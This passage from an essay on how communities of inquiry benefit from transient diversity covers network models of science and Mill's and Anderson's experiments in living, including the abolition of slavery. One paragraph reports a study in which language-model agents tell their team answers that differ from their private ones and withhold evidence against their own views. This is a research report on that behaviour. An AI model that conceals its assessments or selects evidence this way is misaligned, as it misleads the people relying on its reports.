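Zollman concludes that a community should aim for transient diversity, meaning variety that lasts long enough for people to test the options properly and then gives way to agreement. Limited contact or stubbornness can produce it, but neither is good in itself, and together they do more harm than either alone. Anyone who wanted to encourage stubborn dissenters would need to make sure that evidence reached them easily, while a community of open-minded people has more reason to worry about everyone hearing the same thing at the same time.

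This differs from Kitcher's community optimum, which lasts until somebody finds an answer that everyone recognizes. His model therefore cannot show a group that keeps disagreeing after it has enough evidence to agree. In Zollman's model, no single result settles the matter, and people who stay with the worse option for too long get worse results themselves and may keep others from agreeing.

Diversity can also do harm while it lasts. If the options are medical treatments, some patients receive the worse one for longer so that the profession can be surer which one is worse. Zollman accepts that ways of preserving diversity can have serious drawbacks, and says that whether they are worthwhile depends on the problem. Diversity helps with difficult problems and matters little with easy ones, and later tests made this limit clearer.

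The argument for keeping some variety is strongest when one option is much better than another but the evidence is hard to read, because results vary a great deal or there are few of them. A treatment that saves many more lives than its rival may still look worse in the first twenty patients. In such cases, settling on one option too early is both likely and harmful. Less is at stake in Zollman's own example, where a group that settles on a success rate of 0.499 instead of 0.5 loses one success in every thousand trials, which hardly seems worth years of delay to prevent.

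The model also assumes that each method's success rate never changes. Zollman admits that real theories differ because a success may open up new applications or use up one of a limited supply. *Communication and Diversity* adds that a new technique often improves as scientists become familiar with it and better at applying it. If so, its first results will understate what it can eventually do, and people who always choose what looks best now will be even quicker to abandon it.

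## 2011 to 2026: Tests of whether the formal results hold up

Zollman's simulations seem to support two claims. One is that a group learns better when its members see less of one another's work, and the other is that it benefits from transient diversity. The second could be true even if the first were false, because a group might stay diverse in some other way while still sharing everything it finds. Later work supports the second claim much better than the first.

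### How often fewer links help

Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran the 2007 version of the model under a much wider range of conditions. In their example, doctors know that an old drug works half the time and are unsure whether a new one works slightly more often or slightly less. Zollman had set the new drug's success rate at 0.501. Rosenstock and colleagues raised it in steps to 0.7, varied the number of patients each doctor treats in a round, and used networks of 4 to 100 doctors. They ran each combination at least 10,000 times and compared the cycle with the complete network.

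With ten doctors who each treat 1,000 patients a round, the cycle's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new drug's success rate reached 0.51, and disappeared at 0.525. In this version of the model, a set of results counts against the new drug if fewer than half the patients recover. The table gives the chance of this happening when the new drug is the better one, which helps to explain why the advantage shrank.

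| True success rate of the new drug | One doctor's 1,000 patients mislead | Ten doctors' pooled 10,000 patients mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 46% | 42% |
| 0.51 | 25% | 2% |
| 0.525 | 5% | less than one in a million |

At 0.501, pooling hardly improves the evidence, and it exposes all ten doctors to the same bad luck. At 0.51, a single doctor's results still mislead quite often, but pooled results seldom do, so sharing helps the doctors.

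Larger groups also benefit less from the cycle. With 100 doctors and a success rate of 0.501, doctors in the cycle always found the better drug, and doctors in the complete network found it 99.12 percent of the time. But the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network. Doctors in the cycle would treat nearly 200 million patients before they agreed, while those in the complete network would treat 2 million.

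The cycle's advantage grew when each doctor treated fewer patients per round. If ten doctors treat ten patients each and the new drug works 51 percent of the time, their pooled results still mislead them about 38 percent of the time. Rosenstock and colleagues found that groups needed roughly the same total number of results before they agreed, whatever the batch size. Small batches do harm because the doctors reconsider more often, each time based on fewer new results, which are more subject to chance.

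Rosenstock and colleagues never saw Zollman's ordering of the networks reverse, but under most of the conditions they tried, they detected no difference between the networks. The choice of network could still matter for most real questions. Researchers settle easy questions quickly, so the ones they are still arguing about are probably harder than the typical problem in a simulation.

Rosenstock and colleagues admit that nobody knows which settings match which real communities. They think such models provide "how-potentially" stories, which describe something that might happen in real communities and deserves investigation. A model meant only to prove that something is possible needs just one example, but a how-potentially story is more persuasive if the effect survives changes in the model, or if we have good reason to think real communities meet its conditions. They conclude that their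 results should make us somewhat less worried about too much communication, but they don't claim that the effect never occurs.

### Exploring without hiding anything

It is odd to advise people to share less data exactly when data are scarce. Rosenstock and colleagues think such a group has better remedies. Its members could demand more evidence before they abandon an option, or they could sometimes try the option that looks worse. Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman modeled this second remedy in 2016. When Rosenstock and colleagues reran that model with eight people, the cycle did better than the complete network if each person explored 5 percent of the time, but the complete network did better if they explored 35 percent of the time. Sharing less data no longer helps a group whose members explore enough on their own.

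Not everyone has to explore. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) consider customers who arrive one at a time, read every earlier review of two products, choose one and review it. Each customer cares only about getting a good product. If they all choose the product with the better average so far, there is some chance that they will all choose the worse one, however many customers arrive. When the products are close in quality and each starts with $N_0$ reviews, this chance is at least of the order of $1/\sqrt{N_0}$, so a hundred times as many initial reviews would lower this minimum only about tenfold.

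An optimist gives an option the benefit of the doubt when it has had few trials. She ranks each option by

$$\hat\mu+\sqrt{\eta/n},$$

up to a maximum of 1, where $\hat\mu$ is its average so far, $n$ is the number of trials it has had and $\eta$ measures how optimistic she is. Suppose an old treatment works half the time and has had so many trials that its bonus is negligible, while a new one has succeeded in only 3 of 10. People who go by the averages will choose the old one. With $\eta$ at 9.2, an optimist adds 0.96 to the new treatment's average of 0.3, so she tries it. If it really works 60 percent of the time, about twenty more trials should bring its average up to one half, and soon everyone will want it. If it really works 30 percent of the time, the optimists will give it up after about 230 trials, when the bonus has fallen to 0.2.

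Banihashem and colleagues prove that a small share of such people is enough. Let $T$ be the number of customers, $\Delta$ the difference between the products' success rates, and $q$ the chance that any given customer is an optimist. Up to a constant factor, the community's expected total loss from choosing the worse product is at most

$$T\,e^{-c\eta}\,\Delta\,\bigl(1+\log(1/\Delta)\bigr)+\frac{\eta_{\max}}{q\,\Delta},$$

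where $c$ is a positive constant and $\eta_{\max}$ limits how far anyone's judgment may stray from the averages. The first part covers the possibility that bad luck defeats even the optimists, and the second is the cost of the trials. If the optimists are extreme, in that $\eta$ grows with the logarithm of $T$, then the total loss also grows only with the logarithm of $T$, which is about as slowly as any method could achieve. (In the example, 9.2 is the natural logarithm of 10,000.) Halving the share of optimists at most doubles the second part of the limit. It does not bring back the failure in which nearly everyone chooses the worse product indefinitely.

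For any fixed $\eta$, some chance of that failure remains even if everyone is a mild optimist, and pessimism about untested options does not help either. The theorem also depends on everyone else responding to evidence. They may be pessimistic about unfamiliar products, but their estimates must stay within a range around the averages that narrows as reviews accumulate.

### People who never change their minds

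Some dissenters would not meet that condition, because no amount of evidence moves them. Rosenstock and colleagues report that Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner (2015) added such researchers to a network model, where they simply try to win the community over to their view. In that model, densely linked networks did better than sparse ones.

A small example suggests why. Suppose a new drug works 51 percent of the time, but one doctor always reports a success rate of 47 percent. Each doctor treats 1,000 patients a round, and all the honest ones are trying the new drug. In a cycle, the biased doctor's neighbor sees his results, her own and those of one honest neighbor, an average of 1,490 successes in 3,000 cases. That is less than half, so she will probably turn against the drug. In a complete network of ten, she would see about 5,060 successes in 10,000 cases, which is more than half, because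 she would see the results of all nine honest doctors.

The optimists and the biased doctor both disagree with the majority. The optimists do so because an option has had few trials, and their own trials provide the missing evidence, while the biased doctor disagrees whatever the trials show. Stubbornness does less damage if the stubborn person reports results honestly. Someone who used the better drug out of blind loyalty but published accurate results would be about as useful to colleagues as an optimist.

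### Other ways to keep variety

Models quite unlike Zollman's support the claim that transient diversity helps. Smaldino, Pérez Velilla and Werling (2024), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, review six families of models from biology, economics, management and philosophy. They conclude that anything that prolongs a group's diversity will improve the solution the group settles on, but the group will take longer to reach it.

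In one of these families, problems are hard because parts of a solution depend on one another, not because the evidence is noisy. Suppose a farm yields 5 tons with its old seed and no irrigation, 3 tons with new seed alone, 4 with irrigation alone and 8 with both. A farmer who changes one thing at a time and keeps only improvements will stay at 5 tons. So will her neighbors, if they copied her before any of them had found the better combination. When there are many such choices, farmers can get stuck on many different combinations, and a group that starts from several of them and converges slowly is more likely to find a good one.

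Smaldino and colleagues list many things that delay agreement in such models. Links between people can be sparse or open only occasionally. People can start with different ideas, search in different ways, copy one another imperfectly or refuse to switch for a small improvement. A little distrust between groups also helps, though a lot can divide them permanently.

These effects interact. If a group already has one source of variety, a dense network may serve it better than a sparse one, as Zollman found when he modeled stubborn researchers.

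People can also keep variety by not always copying the best solution they see. Suppose your solution scores 5 and you can see others that score 6, 7 and 9. You could copy the 9, as everyone else who sees it will, or pick one of the three at random. In simulations of problems like the farmer's, groups that copy a random better solution improve more slowly at first than groups that copy the best one, but they usually finish with a better result, even when everyone can see many other people's work.

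This rule is more attractive than ignoring one's colleagues because nobody has to accept a worse solution than the one they already have. But people who copy the best still do better early on, and in a mixed group they later benefit from what the others discover. Each person therefore has some reason to leave the less greedy copying to somebody else.

A group may not need different types of people. In *Tolerance for failure unleashes the benefits of cognitive diversity*, Sulik, Bahrami and Deroy argue that earlier landscape models confused the benefit of a mixed group with that of a moderately independent one. Eight people who always copy others and two who never do have the same average independence as ten people who each rely on themselves a fifth of the time.

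Sulik and colleagues simulated groups of 40 researchers exploring a landscape with two hills. In some groups everyone was equally willing to copy, and in others this willingness varied around the same average. The two kinds of group did about equally well. Mixed groups could do better only when the researchers kept going in a direction for a while after their results got worse. So a community might get much of the benefit of dissent if all its members are somewhat independent, without a special class of dissenters. It can benefit more from having different kinds of people if it lets them fail for a time.

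In the models that Smaldino and colleagues review, everyone agrees on how good each solution is, wants the same thing and shares information willingly. When these conditions don't hold, variety may lead to deadlock instead of a better solution.

### Experiments with people

Smaldino and colleagues also review experiments on human groups, which give mixed results. Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd (2016) had people play a game in which they mixed ingredients into potions to stop a virus. A successful potion became an ingredient for later ones, so a group's early successes shaped what it could make afterwards. No group escaped the limits of its early choices when every player could see everyone else's work, but more than half escaped them when players had only partial contact. Separate teams had time to develop different potions, which they could combine when they met.

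In an experiment by Winter Mason and colleagues (2008), people in linked groups searched for high payoffs. Fully connected groups did best when there was only one good solution, but groups with mostly local links and a few distant ones did better when there were several good solutions and some were better than others. This fits both the landscape models and the finding by Rosenstock and colleagues that networks matter only for hard problems.

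But when Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) ran a larger study with complex problems, the fully connected groups did best. Smaldino and colleagues reply that these players, unlike simulated ones, kept trying different things even though they could see one another's solutions. Jesse Shore and colleagues (2015) found that players in a similar task took account of what their neighbors were doing and avoided repeating it, which supports this reply. Mason and Watts's study therefore counts against the claim that people should communicate less, but not against the claim about variety.

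In all these tasks, players could check their scores during the session. The experiments therefore show how people divide a search when they can recognize success, which is the easiest case for all the models in this literature.

### Different beliefs or different practice

Philosophers have long debated what to do when someone as well informed and capable as you disagrees with you. Many say you should conciliate, which means moving your opinion toward theirs. If everyone did so, it might seem that a community would lose the variety it needs.

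Justin, Šešelja and colleagues, in *The Mix Matters*, tested this with groups of 3 to 12 simulated scientists who choose between two methods with success rates of 0.501 and 0.500. After sharing their results, the scientists either kept their own estimates or averaged them with everyone else's. The researchers ran each combination of rules 1,000 times, for 10,000 rounds each. When the scientists always used the method they rated higher, the averaging groups found the better method much less often. Their members always agreed, so an early run of bad luck could turn them all against the better method.

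The difference disappeared when each scientist had a 0.5 percent chance in each round of using the other method. In a group of ten, this adds up to about 500 rounds of one person's work over the whole simulation, or half a million trials of the method the group rates lower. That is enough to expose most mistakes, and it takes up 0.5 percent of the group's effort.

Another rule, which made scientists stay with a method for a set number of rounds after it began to look worse, had less effect. When they stayed for ten rounds, those who kept their own estimates still did better than those who averaged. When they stayed for fifty, groups of ten succeeded 95.7 percent of the time if they kept their own estimates and 93.1 percent if they averaged.

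This simulation is the best evidence so far that pursuing a view without believing it can provide the benefits of disagreement. It doesn't show whether real people would bother to pursue a view they think is mistaken, and Mill thought that only people who believed a view would do their utmost for it.

Scientists can also disagree about theories while agreeing about measurements. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, model this using the dispute between the phlogiston and oxygen theories. Each simulated chemist considers both theories, with a set of predictions and a degree of confidence for each. The chemists can share their predictions, their confidence or both. In one simulation, four chemists observed everything clearly, while twenty received only weak evidence about gas and weight. The twenty came to accept the oxygen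 theory when the others shared their confidence in it. When the chemists shared only their predictions, or nothing, the twenty had still not fully accepted it after 600 rounds.

The well-informed chemists in this simulation happened to be right, but their confidence would presumably have spread just as easily if they had been wrong. Zollman's marble example shows how that can happen when people hear conclusions without the evidence. Hallgren and colleagues say they did not test whether a community gains by keeping a theory it disfavors, because both theories stay available throughout and nobody chooses which experiments to do. Their work explains how a community that has kept two theories might change its mind, but not whether keeping them leads to more discoveries.

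### Dissent that nobody voices

In most of these models people report whatever they find, but real people often keep quiet. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus gave the members of student groups partly different facts about the candidates for a post, then asked each group to choose the best one. The students mostly discussed the facts they all had, so the facts that only some of them knew did not change the choice.

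Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, gave a similar task to teams of AI agents built on nine language models. They also worked out when a small minority with the right answer can win over a team. Let $c$ be the chance that an agent who disagrees with the majority it sees repeats the majority's answer anyway, and let $a$ be the chance that it then adopts that answer privately. Let $\gamma$ measure how much open disagreement moves agents toward the right answer, after subtracting those it moves away. In each round the size of the minority is multiplied by

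$$1-ca+(1-c)\gamma.$$

The minority therefore grows only if $c$, the fraction of the time that dissenters keep quiet, is below $\gamma/(\gamma+a)$. If $a$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.6, the critical value is about 0.55. The minority then grows by 27 percent in a round when dissenters keep quiet 30 percent of the time, and shrinks by 28 percent when they keep quiet 80 percent of the time. If open disagreement tends to move agents away from the right answer, so that $\gamma$ is negative, the minority shrinks however often dissenters speak up.

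To estimate these rates, Mansuri and colleagues compared what each agent told the team with its answer to a separate, private question. The further the agents' silence exceeded the critical value, the less discussion improved their team's accuracy. The same pattern appeared in two of three other sets of problems and was unclear in the third. Telling agents to answer honestly made them withhold less, and telling them to value cohesion made them withhold more.

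When the researchers made agents always repeat the majority's answer, discussion brought almost no benefit. Making them always give their own answer helped only one of the four language models tested this way, because the other three models' public answers already matched their private ones.

Voicing dissent is not enough if nobody shares the reasons for it. Agents that reasoned at length before answering withheld less, but they tended to share evidence for their own answers and withhold evidence against them. They also adopted the majority's answer more readily, so teams often gained more from discussion when the researchers turned this reasoning off. The discussions were short, each team used copies of one language model, and an AI system's private answer may not reflect what it believes, if it believes anything. Still, the results fit Mill's worry about timid thinkers, because a community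 can contain the dissent it needs without benefiting from it.

### What a community may do to keep options open

Restricting communication between scientists to increase variety would be hard, because they want to publish and to hear from one another, and it would keep useful results from people who could act on them. A short period of separation is easier to defend. For example, four teams made images of a black hole from the Event Horizon Telescope's data without consulting one another, and compared the images only afterwards. But the teams were checking one result independently, which is closer to Condorcet's jury than to Zollman's researchers.

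Some ways of preserving variety are plainly wrong. Smaldino and colleagues describe a model in which a dominant group ignores a marginalized group's results, while the marginalized group learns from both. The dominant group has less evidence, so it takes longer to agree and explores more in the meantime. The marginalized group learns from that exploration and finds the right answer more often than it would if everyone listened to everyone, while the dominant group finds it less often. Nobody should preserve an injustice for this benefit. It is more sensible to make sure the dominant group hears the people it has been ignoring, who may by then know something it does not.

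Funding is a less troubling tool. An agency can reserve a small part of its budget for unpopular approaches or, when its reviewers disagree about which proposals are promising, choose among the sound ones by lottery. This keeps every result public. But some researchers would spend years on work that will probably fail, so it seems fair to give them secure jobs or longer grants in return. This approach works best in fields where a few agencies provide most of the money and researchers can change topics without needing a new laboratory.

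Exploration is hardest to justify when it may harm other people. Under a widely accepted rule of medical ethics, doctors may enroll patients in a trial only if they are genuinely uncertain which treatment is better. A doctor who is sure that a treatment is worse may not play devil's advocate by giving it to one patient in two hundred to keep the profession informed, even if that works well in a simulation. But if doctors sincerely disagree, the profession can learn about both treatments while each doctor prescribes the one they think best.

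## From science to morals: experiments in living and moral progress since 1991

A doctor who tries a new drug can count the patients who recover, and doctors who disagree about the drug still agree about what recovery is. Kitcher's and Zollman's models assume that inquiry works this way, so they apply to moral inquiry only if it also has trials, results and a way of recognizing success. Mill describes a possible kind of trial in the third chapter of *On Liberty*, where he calls for "different experiments of living."

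Mill argues that the reasons for letting people hold unpopular opinions are also reasons for letting them live by those opinions. People can be wrong about how to live as well as about what to believe, and others can see what a way of life is worth when somebody tries it. He thinks custom deserves some deference because it is evidence of what earlier generations learned from experience. But their experience may have been too narrow, or they may have misunderstood it. Even if they were right, their conclusions may not suit someone whose character or circumstances are unusual.

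Mill expects few experiments to improve on established practice. He calls the people behind those few "the salt of the earth," and thinks a society will have them only if it gives everyone room to be different. He hopes that time will show which new practices should become customs. This is close to transient diversity, but Mill also thinks some variety should be permanent, because one pattern of life will not fit everyone any more than one pair of boots will. In Zollman's model the better method is better for everybody, so the group no longer needs variety once it has found that method. The assumption that one option is best for everybody is plausible for questions like whether anyone may own slaves, but much less so for whether to marry or enter a monastery.

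Mill allows almost complete freedom of opinion, but he allows experiments in living only at the experimenter's own risk and "short of injury to others." This rules out many of the experiments that would teach us most, because morality is largely about how people treat one another, and a new way of treating others usually affects someone who did not ask for it.

### An experiment on one person

In *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (1991) argues that people can test a conception of the good (an account of what makes a life worth living) by living according to it. Her main example is Mill. His father educated him from early childhood on the principles of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure is the only good and that pleasures differ only in amount. At twenty, Mill realized that he would not be happy even if every reform he wanted came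 about, and he was depressed for months. Bentham's theory gave him no remedy. He recovered partly by reading Wordsworth's poems, and later argued that some pleasures are better in kind than others.

Mill's upbringing is the experiment here, and his crisis and recovery are the result. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, quotes Anderson's standard of success, which is that a conception of the good should give a person a "personally compelling" way of understanding herself that can explain and resolve her crisis. Bentham's conception failed Mill on both counts.

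Mill's breakdown and recovery are suggestive but weak evidence against Bentham. They are a single case with no comparison, and overwork or a severe father might explain the breakdown just as well. A Benthamite could add that Wordsworth helped because the poems gave Mill pleasure. Still, an account of the good life is in some trouble if the person most carefully trained to live by it can't bear to. The example also concerns only what was good for Mill, not what people owe one another.

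### Experiments on whole communities

Ryan Muldoon, who built the landscape models of research with Weisberg, extended Mill's idea to groups in a 2015 paper that Schliesser discusses. Muldoon argues that large experiments in living can explore what is right as well as what is good. People with different values work out new rules for living together, and living under those rules gives them reasons to keep or change the rules. They may also learn why some of their existing arrangements work so well. He thinks the rules are never fully justified, because new competing perspectives keep appearing.

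Schliesser's own example is New Lanark, the Scottish mill village that Robert Owen ran in the early nineteenth century before he became a famous socialist. Owen housed his workers well, educated them and put off child labor so that children could go to school. The village made him a lot of money. He called it an experiment and said it proved that his principles applied to all people at all times. Schliesser points out that Owen published neither his methods nor his data, and that the villagers learned his principles from a very early age.

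The early teaching is the more serious defect. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a new set of rules is better than the old one. Suppose also that people who try the new rules approve of them 80 percent of the time if they are better and 40 percent of the time if they are worse. When one village approves, the chance that the rules are better rises to

$$\frac{0.3\times 0.8}{0.3\times 0.8+0.7\times 0.4}\approx 0.46,$$

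and the approval of three independent villages would raise it to about 77 percent. But if a village's schools teach the rules so effectively that people approve 90 percent of the time whether or not the rules are better, their approval leaves the chance at 30 percent, however many such villages there are.

Owen later helped to found communities that people joined by choice, most famously New Harmony in Indiana, which broke up within three years. Because members were free to leave, their departures were evidence about its way of life. Volunteers are not a fair sample of humanity, though. A way of life that fails for enthusiasts will probably fail for other people too, but success among enthusiasts may not carry over to everyone else.

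### Agreement as the measure of success

In two later books, Kitcher took up the problem of recognizing success. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he treats ethics as a social technology that people developed to solve the problems of living together. A change is progress if it solves such a problem, just as a new plow can improve on an old one even though there is no perfect plow. In *Moral Progress* (2021), he tests a change by whether the people it affects would accept it in a discussion that included all of them, used the best available information and gave each person's concerns a sympathetic hearing.

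Anderson has a similar standard. In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), a podcast interview from the Prindle Institute for Ethics, she says that principles of right and wrong are those that people "can will together." What people can accept is partly a matter of fact, so philosophers, who are few and unrepresentative, cannot discover it on their own. She follows the American pragmatist John Dewey, who preferred to start from the principles people already have and ask how well everyone can live with them. He gave up looking for principles that hold in all possible worlds.

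Moral philosophers often use imaginary cases instead. In a paper on abortion, Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined that people grow from seeds that drift through windows and take root in carpets. Anderson replies that if people reproduced this way, society would be so different that we have no idea which rules would suit it. She adds that people often regret real decisions they had thought about carefully, so decisions they only imagine making should count for even less. This seems right about strange worlds, but it is a little unfair to Thomson, who was trying to isolate one feature of a moral problem. Such a case can show that an argument is inconsistent, even if it doesn't show how a new rule would work in practice.

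On these views, people test a moral rule by living under it. The result of the trial is what happens to them, and it succeeds if everyone who has to live under the rule can accept it. Anderson's main historical test of this idea is the abolition of slavery.

### The campaign against slavery

Moral and political philosophers mostly took slavery for granted. According to the Open University, Jean Bodin called for abolition in the 1570s and Antonio Vieira in the 1650s, but Britain had no organized and principled critique of slavery until John Woolman and his fellow Quakers began writing in the eighteenth century. The Sentience Institute, which studies social movements, dates the founding committee of the later national campaign to 1787. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown attributes the timing to circumstances that the American Revolution and its aftermath created.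 If Brown is right, a new argument alone did not turn Britain against the slave trade.

The campaigners argued in pamphlets, poems and sermons, but they also petitioned Parliament and boycotted sugar grown by slaves, which united people of different classes and religions, according to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023). A conservative reaction to the French Revolution halted them for a time. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire in 1833. HistPhil credits both the activists in Britain and the resistance of enslaved people across the Atlantic.

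Anderson opens a lecture on abolition with the story of John Newton, who captained a slave ship and later wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace." He raped, tortured and killed some of the people he carried, and his sincere religious faith gave him no scruples about it. According to the University of Bath's summary of the lecture, *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, Newton looked back on this with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously. One man's change of heart can have many causes, but Newton already knew the facts, having seen more of the trade's cruelty than almost any abolitionist. Anderson's explanation is that powerful people easily mistake their own interests for what is right.

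Anderson finds the same bias in Condorcet, who proved the jury theorem and opposed slavery. He wanted women to have equal rights at once, but he proposed to free slaves so gradually that most of those born in his day would have remained slaves for decades. He feared that immediate freedom would wreck the economy and ruin the slaveholders. Anderson thinks he would not have tolerated such a delay for white women. The contrast supports her charge of bias but doesn't prove it, since Condorcet may have thought that only a gradual plan could overcome the slaveholders' opposition. Either way, he relied on a prediction that nobody could check without freeing people.

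### What enslaved people made known

Anderson uses "contention" to mean the ways people reject rules that others impose on them. It includes complaints, demands, and conduct that stops the rules from working as usual. Enslaved people left plantations without a pass, broke tools, and killed and roasted their owners' pigs. Many ran away, and some who escaped wrote about what they had suffered.

Slaves' escapes were evidence on the factual question of whether they were content and better off than free workers in the North, as slaveholders wrote volumes to argue. As Anderson told the Prindle Institute for Ethics, a steady stream of slaves escaped to the North, while no stream of free workers went south asking to be slaves. Both groups knew their own lives much better than any pamphleteer did, and the runaways risked terrible punishment. Their choices were far better evidence than anyone could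 get by imagining life on a plantation.

It did not prove that slavery was wrong, since a slaveholder could reply that the wishes of slaves didn't matter. But those who had defended slavery by claiming that slaves were content had already conceded that those wishes mattered, at least a little.

Anderson also argues that one or two people disliking slavery shows little, but hundreds of thousands organizing against it is strong evidence that people cannot will it together. Slaveholders, however, could not accept abolition, so if any group's refusal is enough to defeat a rule, abolition fails the test too. Anderson could answer that losing the power to own people is not a burden comparable to being owned. Almost everyone now agrees, but that is a moral judgment, which cannot be established by counting objectors.

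### Emancipation as a test of predictions

In 1833 Edward Stanley, Britain's colonial secretary, introduced the bill to abolish slavery and called it a "mighty experiment." Many people at the time took the phrase seriously. The publisher's summary of *The Mighty Experiment* (Drescher, 2004) describes emancipation as a massive social experiment that many thought could change the world. *Introduction* (Gabriel, 2023), which opens a book on how Americans viewed the experiment, explains that some politicians expected disorder and ruined plantations, and doubted that freed people would work.

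The law formally freed some 800,000 people on August 1, 1834, but most of them became "apprentices" who had to keep working for their former owners. All £20 million in compensation went to the owners, not to the people they had enslaved. *Damon’s Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery* reports that 29 of the 31 members of Parliament who owned Caribbean plantations voted for the act, and that apprenticeship did not conflict with the principles of mainstream abolitionists.

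King's Collections' *The apprenticeship system* describes a system that the government hoped would ease the change to freedom and keep the sugar estates supplied with labor. The government sent about sixty special magistrates to Jamaica to protect apprentices, but local magistrates, mostly planters, could have those who refused to work flogged or put on a treadmill. A commission of inquiry heard testimony from apprentices, including James Williams, and concluded that the treadmill at one house of correction was an instrument of torture. Its report roused public opinion in Britain, and all apprentices became fully free on August 1, 1838, earlier than the law required.

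Antigua had skipped apprenticeship and freed everyone at once. According to King's Collections, this succeeded, which counts against predictions like Condorcet's that immediate freedom would bring collapse. But Antigua was an imperfect control because planters owned nearly all the usable land, so freed people had few other ways to make a living and mostly stayed on the estates.

Americans followed the results closely because they expected to face the same choice. Gabriel says that abolitionists judged success by whether people worked more productively once free and whether their education, morals and religion had improved. Abolitionists sent investigators to the islands and published a mass of favorable evidence, while their opponents declared that freedom had brought ruin. The two sides argued about the results for more than thirty years.

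More data could not have ended the argument, because the two sides and the freed people wanted different things. Freed people went on strike for better conditions, left the plantations, and resisted missionaries who tried to tell them how to worship. A planter who counted barrels of sugar would see a family leaving his estate to farm its own land as a failure of the experiment, though for the family it may have been the whole point of being free. Britain also made the results harder to interpret when, in 1846, it began to remove the tariffs that had protected West Indian sugar from foreign competition.

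The results counted against the predictions of chaos and idleness, and so removed an excuse for keeping people enslaved. They could not show that slavery would have been acceptable if free labor had been less productive, but some abolitionists invited that inference. At a celebration of British emancipation in New York in 1854, the newspaper editor Horace Greeley argued that you can whip a slave to plant cotton but cannot whip men to build a Crystal Palace. His argument would have lost its force if forced labor had produced good engineers.

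Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, examines the disputes that followed emancipation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. Each country had to decide what free labor would mean, and freed people contested the terms. She argues that in each country this led to more freedom than many white abolitionists would have reached through moral argument alone, and partly corrected racist beliefs. If she is right, these trials of free labor also changed people's idea of what they were aiming for. This doesn't happen in a bandit problem, where everyone knows from the start what counts as success.

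### Standards in dispute

The quarrel over sugar and independence shows the greatest difficulty in applying the models to morals. If each side judges a trial by its own moral standards, each will think the trial confirms its own view. Pooling results, which helps Zollman's researchers, would then achieve nothing.

Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes judging a moral change by how it came about, not by what it led to. If people changed their norms through learning or discovery, that is a reason to think the new norms are better, and we need not assume in advance that they are. She compares this with a good drug trial, in which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the real drug. This guards against wishful thinking, so we trust the result more, though it may still be wrong. Moral inquiry needs similar protection against the bias of the powerful, and it gets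 some when everyone affected can help design the trial and interpret the results.

We can often apply this test before settling the moral question. Condorcet's plan for gradual emancipation looks suspect because the slaves who would have to wait had no part in making it, and we can see this without deciding how long a wait would be fair. But someone still has to decide who counts as affected. Animals and future people cannot take part in contention, and whether leaving them out biases an inquiry depends on whether they have moral claims, which is often what people disagree about. The test is also of little help in judging changes brought about by force. The end of slavery in the American South was progress, but it happened because slaveholders lost a war, and most of them had not learned that they were wrong.

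A simpler reply is that opponents usually share some standards. Kuhn's chemists weighed their shared standards differently and still eventually agreed. Slaveholders and abolitionists agreed that misery was bad and that bloodshed after emancipation would count against it, so the results could undermine either side's position. But few chemists, unlike slaveholders, stood to lose a fortune if they weighed the evidence differently.

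### Who pays for the trial, and who hears the result

Mill's rule that people experiment at their own risk would have excluded most of the experiments described so far. Mill's father chose the one Mill lived through, Owen chose the one at New Lanark, and Parliament imposed apprenticeship on people who wanted complete freedom.

Keeping things as they are does not avoid the problem of consent. Enslaved people had not consented to slavery, so the lack of consent to a new arrangement was hardly a reason to prefer the old one. It matters more whether the people who bear the burden of a trial can refuse or leave, and whether they have a say in when it ends. The British campaign for a living wage, the University of Bath's example of a modern movement, does fairly well by this measure. It began with faith groups and citizen activists, and employers joined one after another, so each could see how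 paying more had worked for others. Apprenticeship did badly by the same measure, and the people subjected to it had the best information about how it worked.

Their information might never have reached anyone who could act on it. In Zollman's complete network everyone sees every result, but planters did not want to hear their apprentices' evidence, and it took a commission and a pamphlet campaign to bring it to the British public. Powerful people can also explain away evidence they cannot avoid seeing. In 1851 the Louisiana doctor Samuel Cartwright claimed that slaves who ran away had a disease, which he named drapetomania.

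Anderson thinks this is why talk is seldom enough. During the American civil rights movement, she says, segregationists were happy to discuss matters forever. Boycotts, strikes and marches made it impossible for them to carry on as usual, and television showed the rest of the country how violent segregation was.

But disruption can make people give in without teaching them anything. By Anderson's own account, Northern businesses pressed their Southern branches to desegregate partly because the publicity was bad for trade. A movement with a bad cause can organize a boycott too, and the University of Bath notes that social movements may be reactionary and may fail. Keeping the new norm after the pressure ends is one sign that people have learned something, although they may also keep it out of habit. A single success cannot show how often contention leads to better norms.

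### Arguing for a view and living by it

A scientist who pursues a theory usually has to do work that might show it to be false, but a person can defend an ethical view for a lifetime without living by it. A professor who keeps nearly all of her income may argue that everyone should give most of theirs to the poor. The argument may be sound, but nobody learns from it what such a life is like or whether people can keep it up.

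This separation lets a community explore by argument what it should not explore in practice. Fleisher's rule that moral reasons override the interests of inquiry forbids people to try out a dangerous moral view on others, but they can still argue for it and see how others answer. A community can also learn from people who practice a view without arguing for it. For example, a family that gives up slave-grown sugar shows its neighbors that this is possible and how hard it is.

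Some moral changes are too large for a few people to try, like the methods in Kitcher's model that need a critical mass. A planter who freed his workers in 1820 would have provided little evidence about a society without slavery, because his neighbors would still have owned theirs. Abolition across a whole island, such as Antigua, could provide that evidence.

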